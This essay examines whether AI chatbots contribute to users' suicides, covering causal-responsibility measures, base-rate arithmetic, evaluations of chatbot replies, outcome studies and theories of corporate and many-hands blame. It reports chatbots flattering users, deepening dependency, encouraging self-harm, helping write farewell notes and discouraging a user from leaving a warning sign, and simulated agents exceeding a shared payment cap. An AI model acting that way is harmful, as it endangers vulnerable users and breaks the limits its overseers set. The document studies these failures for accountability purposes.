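It matters that the man read both the website and the chatbot's reply. If he had never opened the website, it would score 0, like Billy's rock. The reply would then score 1 if it is reasonable to imagine that he would have left the website unopened even without the reply, and 1/2 if it is not. Chockler and Halpern face the same choice about Suzy, who scores 1 only if one may imagine Billy's perfectly accurate throw missing. For the man, the choice depends on how determined he was to find the information, which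 his search history might help to show.

The score also depends on how one divides the events. Suppose that a chatbot produced 400 flattering replies over several months, and that any 200 of them would have been enough to draw a user away from his friends. Each reply scores only 1/201, because 200 others would have to be removed before that one made a difference. But the decision to release the flattering model, treated as one event, scores 1. Searching a log for a single decisive reply can therefore be a mistake. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) similarly argues from clinical experience that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point and that researchers should study how whole conversations develop.

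Chockler and Halpern call their score the "degree of responsibility", but it measures causal dependence, not blame. A safeguard that failed after years of careful testing would get the same score as one that a manager had switched off to save money. The chatbot's score also falls when more websites publish the same information, even though its maker has behaved no better.

Their separate "degree of blame" is the average score over all the situations that a person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each one seemed. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets scores 1 for the death and the others score 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The calculation can also use what a person should have believed, which brings it closer to the knowledge condition. It is still not a full measure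 of blameworthiness, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, so a marksman who volunteered gets the same 1/10 as one who fired at gunpoint.

### How many users would have died anyway?

A list of deaths, however long, cannot show that chatbots increase suicide. About one person in seven worldwide uses ChatGPT every week, and some of them would die by suicide whatever it wrote. The World Health Organization's estimate of the global rate was 9.0 per 100,000 people in 2019 and 8.9 in 2021, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). At 9 per 100,000, the number of suicides a year among 1.2 billion users would be

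1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000,

or about 2,100 a week, if ChatGPT had no effect at all.

This calculation assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everybody else and that the 1.2 billion are the same people all year. Neither is quite true. The WHO's rate is adjusted to a standard mix of ages, while ChatGPT has few users who are small children and probably not many who are very old. Its users also differ from the world's population in income and country, and people in distress may be especially likely to use it. If the users' rate were half the global one, the estimate would be 54,000 suicides a year, and if it were double, 216,000. Both figures are far larger than the number of deaths that have led to lawsuits or been reported in newspapers.

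Sam Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week had talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died may be a calculation of the same kind. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users when he gave it, and at the global suicide rate about 1,400 of them would have died by suicide each week. If he got his number this way, it is based only on how many people use ChatGPT and how common suicide is, so it isn't evidence that ChatGPT contributed to any of the deaths.

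But the base rate can't show that a chatbot played no part in a particular death. It predicts how many users would die if chatbots had no effect, but not which users. A hospital with a normal death rate may still have killed a patient with the wrong dose, and the way to find out is to read that patient's chart. Harms and benefits can also cancel out. If chatbots led to 5,000 suicides a year and prevented 5,000 others, the total would not change, but a chatbot would still have contributed to each of the first 5,000.

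A falling suicide rate doesn't settle the matter either. Between July 2022 and December 2024, 35,529 Americans aged 15 to 34 died by suicide, 11 per cent fewer than the 39,901 that earlier trends predicted, according to HealthDay's *Launch of 988 Lifeline tied to drop in suicides*. ChatGPT came out and spread during those years, but so did the 988 crisis line. The states where use of the line grew most had the largest falls, though Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* cautioned that the hotline alone may not explain the drop. With changes this large, a 1 per cent rise or fall due to chatbots would be very hard to see, even though it would mean about 1,080 more or fewer deaths a year among 1.2 billion users. Gyges also points out that suicide statistics are generally available only after about two years.

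### What do chatbots reply to suicidal users?

Most research examines only the first link in the causal chain, from a user's message to the chatbot's reply. In October 2024, researchers from RAND, Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. They compared the 9,000 replies with clinicians' judgements of how risky each question was. 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds* reported that ChatGPT answered some of the high-risk questions.

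Like OpenAI's single-prompt tests, these questions miss danger that builds up or that a user only hints at. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a study in which users described plans that only someone who understood the cultural context would recognise as suicidal. GPT-4o mini mentioned the risk in 5.6 per cent of its replies, GPT-4o in 8.3 per cent and GPT-5 in 41.7 per cent. In another study, models were more likely to acknowledge the risk after several disclosures, but 14 per cent of replies still encouraged the user to keep chatting.

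The company Mpathic tested six major models with 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. The models generally handled explicit statements about suicide better than ambiguous ones, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

The largest of these tests comes from Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) reported that newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most of them still helped with tasks such as writing farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. A single reply could recommend getting support and also supply what the user had asked for, so counting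 replies that mention a hotline would make a model look safer than it is. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

A chatbot's warmth is also a poor guide to its safety. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested recent chatbots in conversations with a language model playing vulnerable people, including a suicidal teenage girl. In one case, a sympathetic chatbot deepened the user's dependency and treated suicidal thoughts as normal. At one point, Gemini described a user's wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions without referring the user to help.

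Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes tests of eight popular chatbots, in which researchers needed very little prompting to get detailed information about doses of illicit drugs. The researchers concluded that companies had strengthened protections around suicide but around almost no other mental health condition. This is relevant to Wan, who asked about doses rather than suicide, although Wan's drug was legal.

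All of these tests use invented users, who may not behave like real ones. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) audited more than 20,000 real conversations with a chatbot built for mental health support and found failure rates far below those on standard tests. The result is reassuring about that specialised product, but it may not apply to ChatGPT or romantic companions, which people do not choose for their clinical safeguards. Even a perfect test of a chatbot's replies would not show what people did after reading them.

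### What happens to the people who use them?

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. Daily users of AI had about 30 per cent higher odds of at least moderate depression than other people of similar age, income and education. The survey measured AI use and depression only once, so it could not show whether AI made people depressed, depressed people turned to AI, or something else caused both.

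The same group then tried to separate these possibilities in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), which used repeated surveys to imitate a randomised trial. It compared frequent users' later depression scores with those of similar people who used AI less. Of the 19,099 adults first surveyed, 3,109 returned. Frequent users' scores were 0.18 points lower on a 27-point scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. This is good evidence against a large average effect, although people who fell into crisis may have been less likely to return.

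An average can easily hide rare but severe harm. If AI raised the depression score of one user in 10,000 by 20 points, the average would rise by 0.002 points, which no survey of this size could detect. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers as writing that they could not rule out "substantial effects in a very small subset of individuals". The study also measured depression rather than suicide.

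Studies of heavier or more vulnerable users are more worrying, but they are weaker evidence of cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI over time and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with people. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7 per cent of whom said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure depends on what the teenagers remembered and what each of them counted as encouragement.

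Danish researchers searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders, and 32 who had apparently used chatbots in helpful ways (Aarhus University, *New research: AI chatbots may worsen mental illness*). The true numbers could be much higher, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots. The records also could not show how any of these patients would have fared without a chatbot.

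Other studies report benefits, though few concern suicide directly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them wrote, without being asked, that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These reports deserve to be taken seriously, but they have the same weakness as a list of deaths, since nobody knows what would have happened to the 30 students without Replika. The same paper describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

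*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a better result from a randomised trial on several university campuses. Loneliness fell faster over a semester among students who had an AI tool than among those who did not, but the tool had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or anger. The tool urged students to do things such as thank a friend, and the researchers suspect this explains the benefit. If so, the trial is weak evidence about a chatbot that keeps people talking to it.

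Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, gave 299 adults with depression or anxiety a chatbot that Slingshot AI had trained for mental health. Symptoms fell substantially within ten weeks, although 57 per cent of participants were in a group that did not respond. The study had no comparison group, and people who seek help when they feel worst often improve anyway. In another small trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, depression scores fell by 2.7 points with a therapy chatbot and 2.5 with ordinary ChatGPT. Clinicians commonly regard a fall of 3.3 points as a meaningful improvement, and neither group reached it.

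RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. Of those who had asked chatbots for mental health advice, 91.7 per cent rated it somewhat or very helpful, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026). These ratings may not show that the advice helped, because users also gave high ratings to the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw.

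### Can the logs answer the sceptics?

Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that people are blaming chatbots for suicides without enough evidence. Psychiatrists often cannot predict even their own patients' suicides. One literature review found that about half of those who died by suicide had denied any suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. Suicide has many causes, and people are likely to turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. The article argues that blaming the chatbot means assuming the person's despair would have disappeared without it, and that nothing supports this assumption.

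The warning is fair for anyone who reads a headline that mentions both a chatbot and a death. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* also urges caution about press reports, which tend to repeat the conclusions of relatives and journalists. But the sceptics ask for too much. A chatbot can contribute to a death without causing the person's despair, if it discourages them from getting help or makes a suicide attempt more likely to be fatal. And people can often trace the causes of an event afterwards even if nobody could have predicted it, as crash investigators do.

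One of Techdirt's own examples suggests instead that a small outside event can decide how a suicidal crisis ends. Marisa Russello became suicidal so suddenly one evening that, if her psychiatrist had asked at their last session, she could truthfully have said she wasn't considering it. She survived because something interrupted her attempt. Her story does show how unpredictable a crisis can be, but a chatbot's reply could still decide how one ends, for better or worse.

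Chat logs also contain evidence that psychiatrists usually lack. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. A log can show whether a user's suicidal thoughts began before they talked to the chatbot, how those thoughts changed, and what the user said about acting on its replies.

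Gyges uses Adam Raine's reported conversations to argue that ChatGPT did what no book could have done, because its advice depended on his circumstances. In the most important example, Adam reportedly wrote that he wanted to leave out a sign of his plans so that someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to. This is much stronger evidence that ChatGPT contributed to his death than the number of hours he spent online, because ChatGPT discouraged a step that could have saved him. It still isn't proof, since his family might have missed the sign or he might have changed his mind about leaving it.

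Gyges goes further and concludes that Adam would probably have lived without ChatGPT, since most suicidal teenagers never make an attempt and most attempts are not fatal. That inference is weaker because, by Gyges's own account, Adam had already made several attempts, which put him at far higher risk than the average suicidal teenager. In the case of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died in July 2025, Gyges finds no sign that he needed ChatGPT's help with planning. Any argument that it contributed has to rest on his isolation and on months of validation, and Gyges admits it is hard to say whether he would have died without it.

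Published logs are also unrepresentative. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed 19 logs from people who said a chatbot had harmed them, or from their families. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot frequently acknowledged their feelings, and in a few cases it encouraged self-harm. Such replies therefore do occur outside the laboratory. But without logs from similar people who came to no harm, nobody can tell whether the replies are more common before a tragedy.

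### What study would settle more?

An ordinary trial would be far too small to detect a difference in suicide rates. Among 10,000 people followed for a year, about one suicide would be expected. Researchers would need to follow nearly ten million people for a year, split into two equal groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-fifth difference in the suicide rate at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

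OpenAI has more than a billion users, enough to test whether a safeguard prevents suicides. When it has a safeguard that it expects to help, it could give it to a random half of 100 million users first. In principle, delaying it for the other half by about five weeks would provide enough data. Independent researchers would then compare the two groups' death records, which would require consent and strict protection of privacy. They could also count suicide attempts. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* suggests that for each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others may attempt it, so a study that captured every attempt would need only about half a million people for a year. In practice, it would miss every attempt that never reached a hospital.

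Because chatbots' replies vary randomly, researchers with access to the logs could also find many pairs of users who wrote nearly the same alarming message but got a good reply in one case and a terrible one in the other, and compare what happened to them afterwards. The comparison would be most reliable for the first alarming message, because after that each reply influences what the user writes next. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats, though not the chats themselves.

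If such a study found that people who got the bad reply died at R times the rate of those who got the good one, then at least

(R − 1) ÷ R

of the deaths in the first group would not have happened in that period without the bad reply. If R were 2, that would be half of them, and if it were 1.2, a sixth. The study would not show which deaths they were. For that, investigators would have to go back to the individual logs and look for exchanges like the one in which Adam wrote that he wanted someone to stop him.

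## Can a company be at fault when none of its staff is?

Some philosophers think that a company can deserve blame for a death even when nobody who works there does. Suppose investigators conclude that a chatbot contributed to a user's death, but everyone they interview at the company turns out to have done their job reasonably well. On this view, the company could still deserve blame. The user's family may suspect that someone is evading blame, and they will often be right.

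### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands when writing about government officials. His *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) rejects two easy answers to it. The first is to blame whoever is at the top. Thompson later pointed out that leaders who publicly "take responsibility" usually suffer little for it, and that the gesture tends to end the search for the people who made the mistakes. The second is to blame only the organisation, which means treating its members as all equally guilty or all excused. An engineer at a chatbot company who objected to a release would then be judged the same as the manager who overruled her.

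The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in the 1990s. She focused on answerability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes from liability. A standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its manufacturer had reused software from earlier models but removed the hardware that had prevented such overdoses in them. When hospitals reported injuries, the company at first replied that the machine could not have caused them. The programmer, the engineers who removed the hardware, the staff who dismissed the reports and the operators who had got used to constant error messages all contributed to the overdoses.

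*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, 2015) defines the problem of many hands as a morally problematic gap in a group's distribution of responsibility. The words "morally problematic" are needed because nobody has to be to blame for plain bad luck. The definition also covers duties, so a company can have a gap before anyone is hurt if nobody there has the job of preventing an obvious danger.

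People use "many hands" for two situations that call for different remedies. In the first, someone was at fault but investigators cannot find out who. In the second, investigators know what everybody did, but no individual meets the conditions for blame. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, makes a similar distinction between finding the responsible individual and holding any one individual responsible. He adds that AI makes the first task harder because people often work on the same software years apart and in different companies, so investigators need records of who did what and when.

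Even good investigators may choose not to single out individuals, as the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately did. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, criticises the commission's report for phrases such as "information was not shared", which don't show who failed to share it. He thinks investigators could have identified many more of the people who failed, even in a disaster of that size. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update has the same defect, because "we decided" doesn't show who made the decision.

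Until outsiders can see OpenAI's records, it is too early to conclude that no individual was at fault in Adam Raine's death.

### Four small changes

An invented case with complete and honest records makes it easier to judge whether such cases exist. Four teams at a chatbot company are working on improvements at the same time. One gives the chatbot a warmer tone, another lets it remember more of a user's earlier conversations, a third makes it better at staying in character during role play, and the fourth relaxes a filter that keeps interrupting harmless conversations about grief. The company's rules forbid any change that more than doubles the chance of a harmful reply in a conversation where the user mentions suicide. In the current version, that chance is 0.1 per cent. Each team tests its own change on that version, finds that the chance rises to 0.2 per cent, and truthfully reports that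 its change is within the limit.

The company then releases all four together. Each change makes the others more dangerous, since a warm chatbot with a long memory has more influence over a lonely user, and a relaxed filter lets more of its worst replies through. The chance of a harmful reply is now

0.1% × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1.6%,

sixteen times what it was. In every 100,000 such conversations, the old version produced 100 harmful replies and the new one produces 1,600.

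Each team expected its change to add 100 harmful replies per 100,000 conversations. If each accepts blame only for what it expected, the four together are responsible for 400 of the 1,500 extra replies. The other 1,100 come from the combination, which nobody tested. Giving each team a quarter of the blame for the whole increase doesn't work well either. If any one team had held back its change, harmful replies would have dropped from 1,600 to 800. By that measure, each team accounts for 800 harmful replies and the four together for 3,200, twice the actual total.

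AI agents have broken a shared limit in much the same way. *EAIR* (2026) describes simulated organisations in which each agent could approve payments up to its own limit, while the organisation had a cap on the total. The agents' combined payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. When the researchers increased the pressure to perform, the agents made larger payments and checked the payment history less often. The agents are programs, so this is only weak evidence about how people would behave. But it shows that separate limits can fail to keep the total under a cap even when information about the total is available.

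Somebody should have tested the four changes together. The teams have a good excuse if they did not know about one another's work, though a team that did know should have asked. Arranging that test was the release manager's duty if the company had one, and otherwise the duty of whoever divided the work and gave each team a separate limit.

The limit was also too high, as anyone writing such a rule could calculate. If each change may double the risk, ten changes can multiply it by 1,024. To keep four changes from more than doubling the risk in total, the company would have had to limit each team to an increase of about 19 per cent, because 1.19 to the fourth power is about 2.

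So the example has a likely culprit, and we have to add details to make everybody blameless. Perhaps the manager who wrote the rule did so when the company had a single team, which tested all its changes together, and she left before the company grew. Her successor started two weeks before the release and was still learning how the testing worked. The executives had paid outside experts to review the procedure, and they had approved it. Each excuse is ordinary, but it takes a lot of bad luck for all of them to hold at once.

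They also depend on ignorance, which is becoming harder to claim. Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible without having foreseen exactly which subordinate would make which mistake, because some patterns of failure are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. OpenAI has published an account of how individually promising changes combined badly in its April 2025 update, so an AI company that tests its changes only one at a time can no longer say that nobody had thought of the danger.

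### A launch that most of the managers think unsafe

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company can hold a judgement that most of its members reject. Suppose three managers must decide whether a new chatbot is safe to launch. They agree that it is safe only if the tests were adequate and the filters hold up in long chats. Ana trusts both the tests and the filters, Ben trusts only the tests, and Chloe trusts only the filters.

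| | Were the tests adequate? | Do the filters hold in long chats? | Is the launch safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each manager's are consistent. Two of the three managers think the tests were adequate, two think the filters work, and two think the launch is unsafe. The company cannot act on all three answers. If the managers vote on the tests and the filters, and the company decides from those votes whether the launch is safe, it launches a chatbot that two of them consider unsafe. If they vote only on whether the launch is safe, the company holds the chatbot back but cannot give a reason that a majority accepts, because only one manager faults the tests and only one faults the filters.

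List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty is general. They considered voting methods that accept any consistent set of individual views, count every member equally and treat every question the same way. No such method can guarantee that the group's answers will be complete and consistent. A company that wants consistent decisions must therefore sometimes accept a judgement that most of its members reject. On their view, the company then has judgements of its own. These still depend entirely on what its members think and do, but nobody can work out the company's view on a question just by counting the members' views on it.

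The table is good evidence for that claim, but it doesn't show that the company could be to blame while the managers are not. Ben and Chloe each believe that the launch is unsafe. If they see the result of the vote and keep quiet, they are at fault as individuals, since a short conversation would be enough for them to discover that they are the majority. They have an excuse if they never see the result, perhaps because each fills in a form about one part of the product and a coordinator adds up the answers. In that case, the person who designed the procedure needs to justify it. When a product could contribute to deaths, it would be reasonable to let one manager's serious doubt about either point stop the launch.

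### Can the company itself deserve blame?

Pettit argues that it can. His case begins with the conditions that make it fair to hold anyone responsible, which *Animal Business*, an article about companies' duties to animals, summarises. Applied to the company with four teams, the argument runs:

1. It is fair to hold an agent responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can judge how good they are, and has the control it needs to choose between them.
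2. A company is an agent that faces such choices.
3. It can judge its options.
4. It has control over which one it takes.
5. This company had a duty to test the combined changes, failed to do so and had no excuse.
6. So the company is to blame, whether or not any of its staff are.

The voting example supports the second premise because it suggests that the company's judgements are more than a tally of its members' judgements. The third premise is plausible for any company that can hire clinicians, collect evidence and discuss users' safety at meetings.

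Control is harder to attribute to a company, because a company acts only through people. Pettit compares this to water boiling in a sealed flask. A single molecule cracks the glass, but the temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a company can arrange its posts, targets and deadlines so that someone will release the product on schedule, whoever holds the job. The comparison works well for routine decisions but is less convincing when one manager could have stopped the release by refusing.

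Critics can best attack the fifth premise by asking how the company could have had a duty to test if no person in it had that duty. One answer is that a group can have a duty before anyone has settled who will carry it out. Four siblings can owe their mother a visit before they have decided whose turn it is. Normally, if she waits for months, each sibling is to blame for not having arranged something. The company's case is unusual because each person has an excuse that the company lacks. The new manager had been there for two weeks, but the company had existed for years. No team knew what the other three had found, but the company had all four results in its files and employed people who could have put them together.

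Some philosophers reject the conclusion because they think that only persons can be guilty. *Animal Business* lists Pettit's conditions as necessary, but his argument works only if they are also sufficient, and a critic can object that a company cannot feel remorse or suffer under anyone's anger. Thompson, in *Restoring Responsibility*, doesn't rule out responsible institutions, but he treats persons as the fundamental moral agents and individuals as the ones who finally have to answer. Penalties for a company also fall on people, including junior staff who may lose their jobs and savers whose pension funds own the shares. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended making a whole group answer for the faults of a few members, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* notes that such arrangements typically involve groups with a great deal of solidarity. A company's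 engineers and the savers who own its shares through pension funds have very little solidarity with each other.

A defender of company blame can reply that to blame someone is to demand that they recognise the wrong, answer for it and change, not just to wish them suffering. A company can do all of this. It can admit that its testing rule was defective, compensate the family, rewrite the rule and keep to the new one after everybody involved has left. The company has no feelings, but the people who make its decisions understand what a death means to a family. ChatGPT can also produce an apology, but most philosophers think it does so without any such understanding, so someone can accept company blame without blaming the chatbot.

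This reply seems to succeed only because it makes the company's moral capacities depend on its people's, which brings it close to the weak form of corporate agency that Porter and colleagues accept.

Blaming a company works only if some of the people inside it face the bereaved. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) argues that for some grave harms, a corporate fine without moral blame will not satisfy the victims. It adds that the people inside such organisations are rarely in roles that expose them to those they may have harmed.

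Blaming a company is different from blaming everybody in it. Neil Levy and Alberto Giubilini, whom *Merging Minds* quotes, describe corporate responsibility as individual responsibility "scaled up" and applied to a peculiar kind of agent. On that view, a receptionist at OpenAI does not inherit a share of the company's guilt. Blaming the company also does not reduce the blame its managers might deserve. *The Myth of Zero-Sum Responsibility*, which is about companies whose products damage health, warns that treating individual and corporate responsibility as competing usually favours the company, because the individual closest to the harm is the easiest to see.

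Another argument for blaming the company is that its staff's individual shares of responsibility may not account for the whole wrong. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* points out that individuals may each bear little responsibility for an appalling wrong, because they contributed little, worked under pressure or only partly understood the situation. It then asks whether there is any more responsibility to assign. Thompson agrees that the harm can exceed what the individuals could reasonably answer for, even together. But the company is not necessarily to blame for the rest, because blame does not have to add up to the size of the harm. A hiker who burns down a town by dropping a match is no more careless than one whose match goes out. The 1,100 unexpected replies count against the company only if it had a duty to look for them.

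The best-known real case in this debate is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. A manslaughter prosecution of the company collapsed in 1990 because English law required proof against someone senior enough to count as its controlling mind. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* describes an imaginary shipwreck based partly on this case, which Pettit also discusses. Under the usual theories, no individual or combination of individuals is fully responsible for the harm in the imaginary shipwreck.

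The real staff were at fault, however. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep, the officer in charge of loading did not make sure they were shut, and managers had dismissed captains' requests for a warning light on the bridge. The disaster supports the view that a company can be worse than any one of its members, but it is poor evidence that a company can be at fault when all of them are innocent.

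If only persons can be to blame, the extra harmful replies in the invented case were a terrible accident. The company might still have to pay compensation, and it would owe the families an explanation, but it would have nothing to apologise for. If companies can also be to blame, the company wronged those families and should admit it.

### What the individuals still have to answer for

Thompson's answer is to look harder for responsible individuals before concluding that there are none. A very general description of a disaster can hide the people who caused it. Perhaps nobody is to blame for all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but somebody may well be to blame for skipping the usual precautions when drilling the well. Asking who is responsible for Adam Raine's death may likewise be too broad. Investigators are more likely to find out who decided that flagged accounts did not need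 a person's attention, or who approved tests made up of single questions. Thompson is also suspicious of the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. An engineer who makes a chatbot more flattering cannot clear herself by pointing out that her colleague was ready to do it.

When that search fails, Thompson looks for a way to assign responsibility for future failures. He wants investigators to separate individual mistakes from faults in an organisation's structure, and to name particular people as overseers who must monitor the structure and correct it. If the structure fails again, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the failure. He admits that this adds to the number of people involved, though their duties are better defined. At the company with four teams, one named person would be in charge of the total risk of a harmful reply. The appointment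 would not settle who was to blame for earlier deaths, but it would make another death for which no one can be blamed much less likely.

The overseer also needs the power to stop a release. Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, distinguishes control over a process from control over its outcome. Her subject is AI avatars that stand in for real people, and she thinks a person can be responsible for what an avatar does if, among other things, they can veto its actions and control the outcome. The distinction also fits the four teams, each of which controlled its own process while nobody controlled the result. An overseer who can see the total but cannot stop a release would be in an even worse position, since she would know about the danger but be unable to prevent it, and others could easily blame her.

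Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for the harm the group causes, however little difference their own part made. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that leaving out any one crew would hardly have changed the destruction, yet it seems wrong to conclude that no crew was accountable.

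On this principle, none of the four teams could excuse itself by saying that its change was harmless alone. Each team's members meant to help build and release the chatbot, which then did the harm. But the teams thought they were improving a product within its safety limits, whereas bomber crews know they are dropping bombs. Kutz allows for such differences, because he thinks what a participant owes depends on her role, intentions and relation to the victims. An engineer on the memory team might owe it to the families to be honest about what she did and to help prevent it from happening again, without deserving the anger they could fairly direct at someone who had ignored a warning.

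The principle could also hold too many people accountable. A clerk who answers billing queries intentionally helps the company to succeed, but few people would hold him accountable for what its chatbot tells a suicidal user. To exclude him, Kutz's defenders have to describe the shared activity narrowly, as designing and releasing this chatbot rather than running the business. That is sensible, but people will disagree about borderline cases, such as an employee who wrote advertisements recommending the chatbot to lonely people.

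Braham and van Hees, who take a more formal approach, distinguish two situations that the phrase "many hands" can describe. In a responsibility void, several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Responsibility is fragmented when at least some of those responsible are responsible for different features of the outcome. If one manager is to blame for inadequate tests and another for weak filters, there is no void, even if neither is to blame for everything that went wrong. A family may still find this unsatisfying because nobody is responsible for the death as a whole.

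In their wider work on responsibility, Braham and van Hees ask whether a person contributed to an outcome and had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. By this test, individuals are responsible in some cases where no one seems to be. Suppose all three managers vote to launch a chatbot they know to be dangerous, when two votes would have been enough. Each can truthfully say that the launch would have gone ahead without her vote. But each contributed and could have voted no, so all three are responsible.

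The same test helps locate the gap in the case of the four teams. Each team contributed, and each could have halved the number of harmful replies by holding back its change. But no team had a reason to do so, because nobody had told them the total.

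## Do language models leave harms for which nobody is responsible?

The four teams' problem came from how the company had divided the work, and it could also have arisen at a company making cars or medicines. Some philosophers think learning machines add a separate difficulty, because even a careful person who built a chatbot alone could not know what it would write next. On this view, nobody might be responsible for some deaths, however long investigators looked.

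The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), who starts with the example of a candle. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave and this one behaved normally, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias applies the same reasoning to more complicated machines, which come with a manual. By telling the operator what the machine will do, the manufacturer hands over control of it, and with it the responsibility.

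Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that tracks passenger traffic and keeps adjusting itself to shorten waits. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer did not write the rule the lift was following, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Better engineers could not have removed every such mistake, because the lift learns by trial and error and has to make some errors to learn.

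The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can neither control nor foresee what it will do on a particular occasion.
3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So when the machine does harm on a particular occasion, nobody deserves blame for it.

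Matthias argues for the first two steps but not the third. Oimann and Tollon state the third explicitly in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*: on standard theories, the machine is not enough of an agent to be responsible. Matthias thought society could no longer do without such machines and would have to deal with the gap in its moral practice and laws.

A chatbot resembles the lift in some ways, but its makers keep more control over it. Nobody can work out a language model's replies by inspecting the numbers inside it, so people have to test it, and its replies also depend on what millions of users type. But the model behind ChatGPT stays the same between updates, whereas the lift retrains itself in the building. OpenAI's staff decide when to train a new version and whether to release it. ChatGPT's memory does adapt to individual users, but staff can limit it or switch it off.

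### What exactly would be missing?

Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people strongly feel someone should bear and how much the leading theories can assign to anyone. If a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, there is no gap, because it would be unreasonable to expect someone to be at fault. There can be a gap even when several people are partly to blame, if they are less to blame than the harm seems to warrant. So anyone who claims that a chatbot death leaves a gap has to show both that nobody is sufficiently to blame and that somebody ought to be.

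Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that the single term conceals several problems. They distinguish four, which might look like this in the case of a chatbot:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everybody who worked on the chatbot has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain what they did and why | An engineer cannot tell a family how her training choices led to a reply |
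| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decisions to citizens | A health service offers a chatbot whose private maker will not let anyone inspect it |
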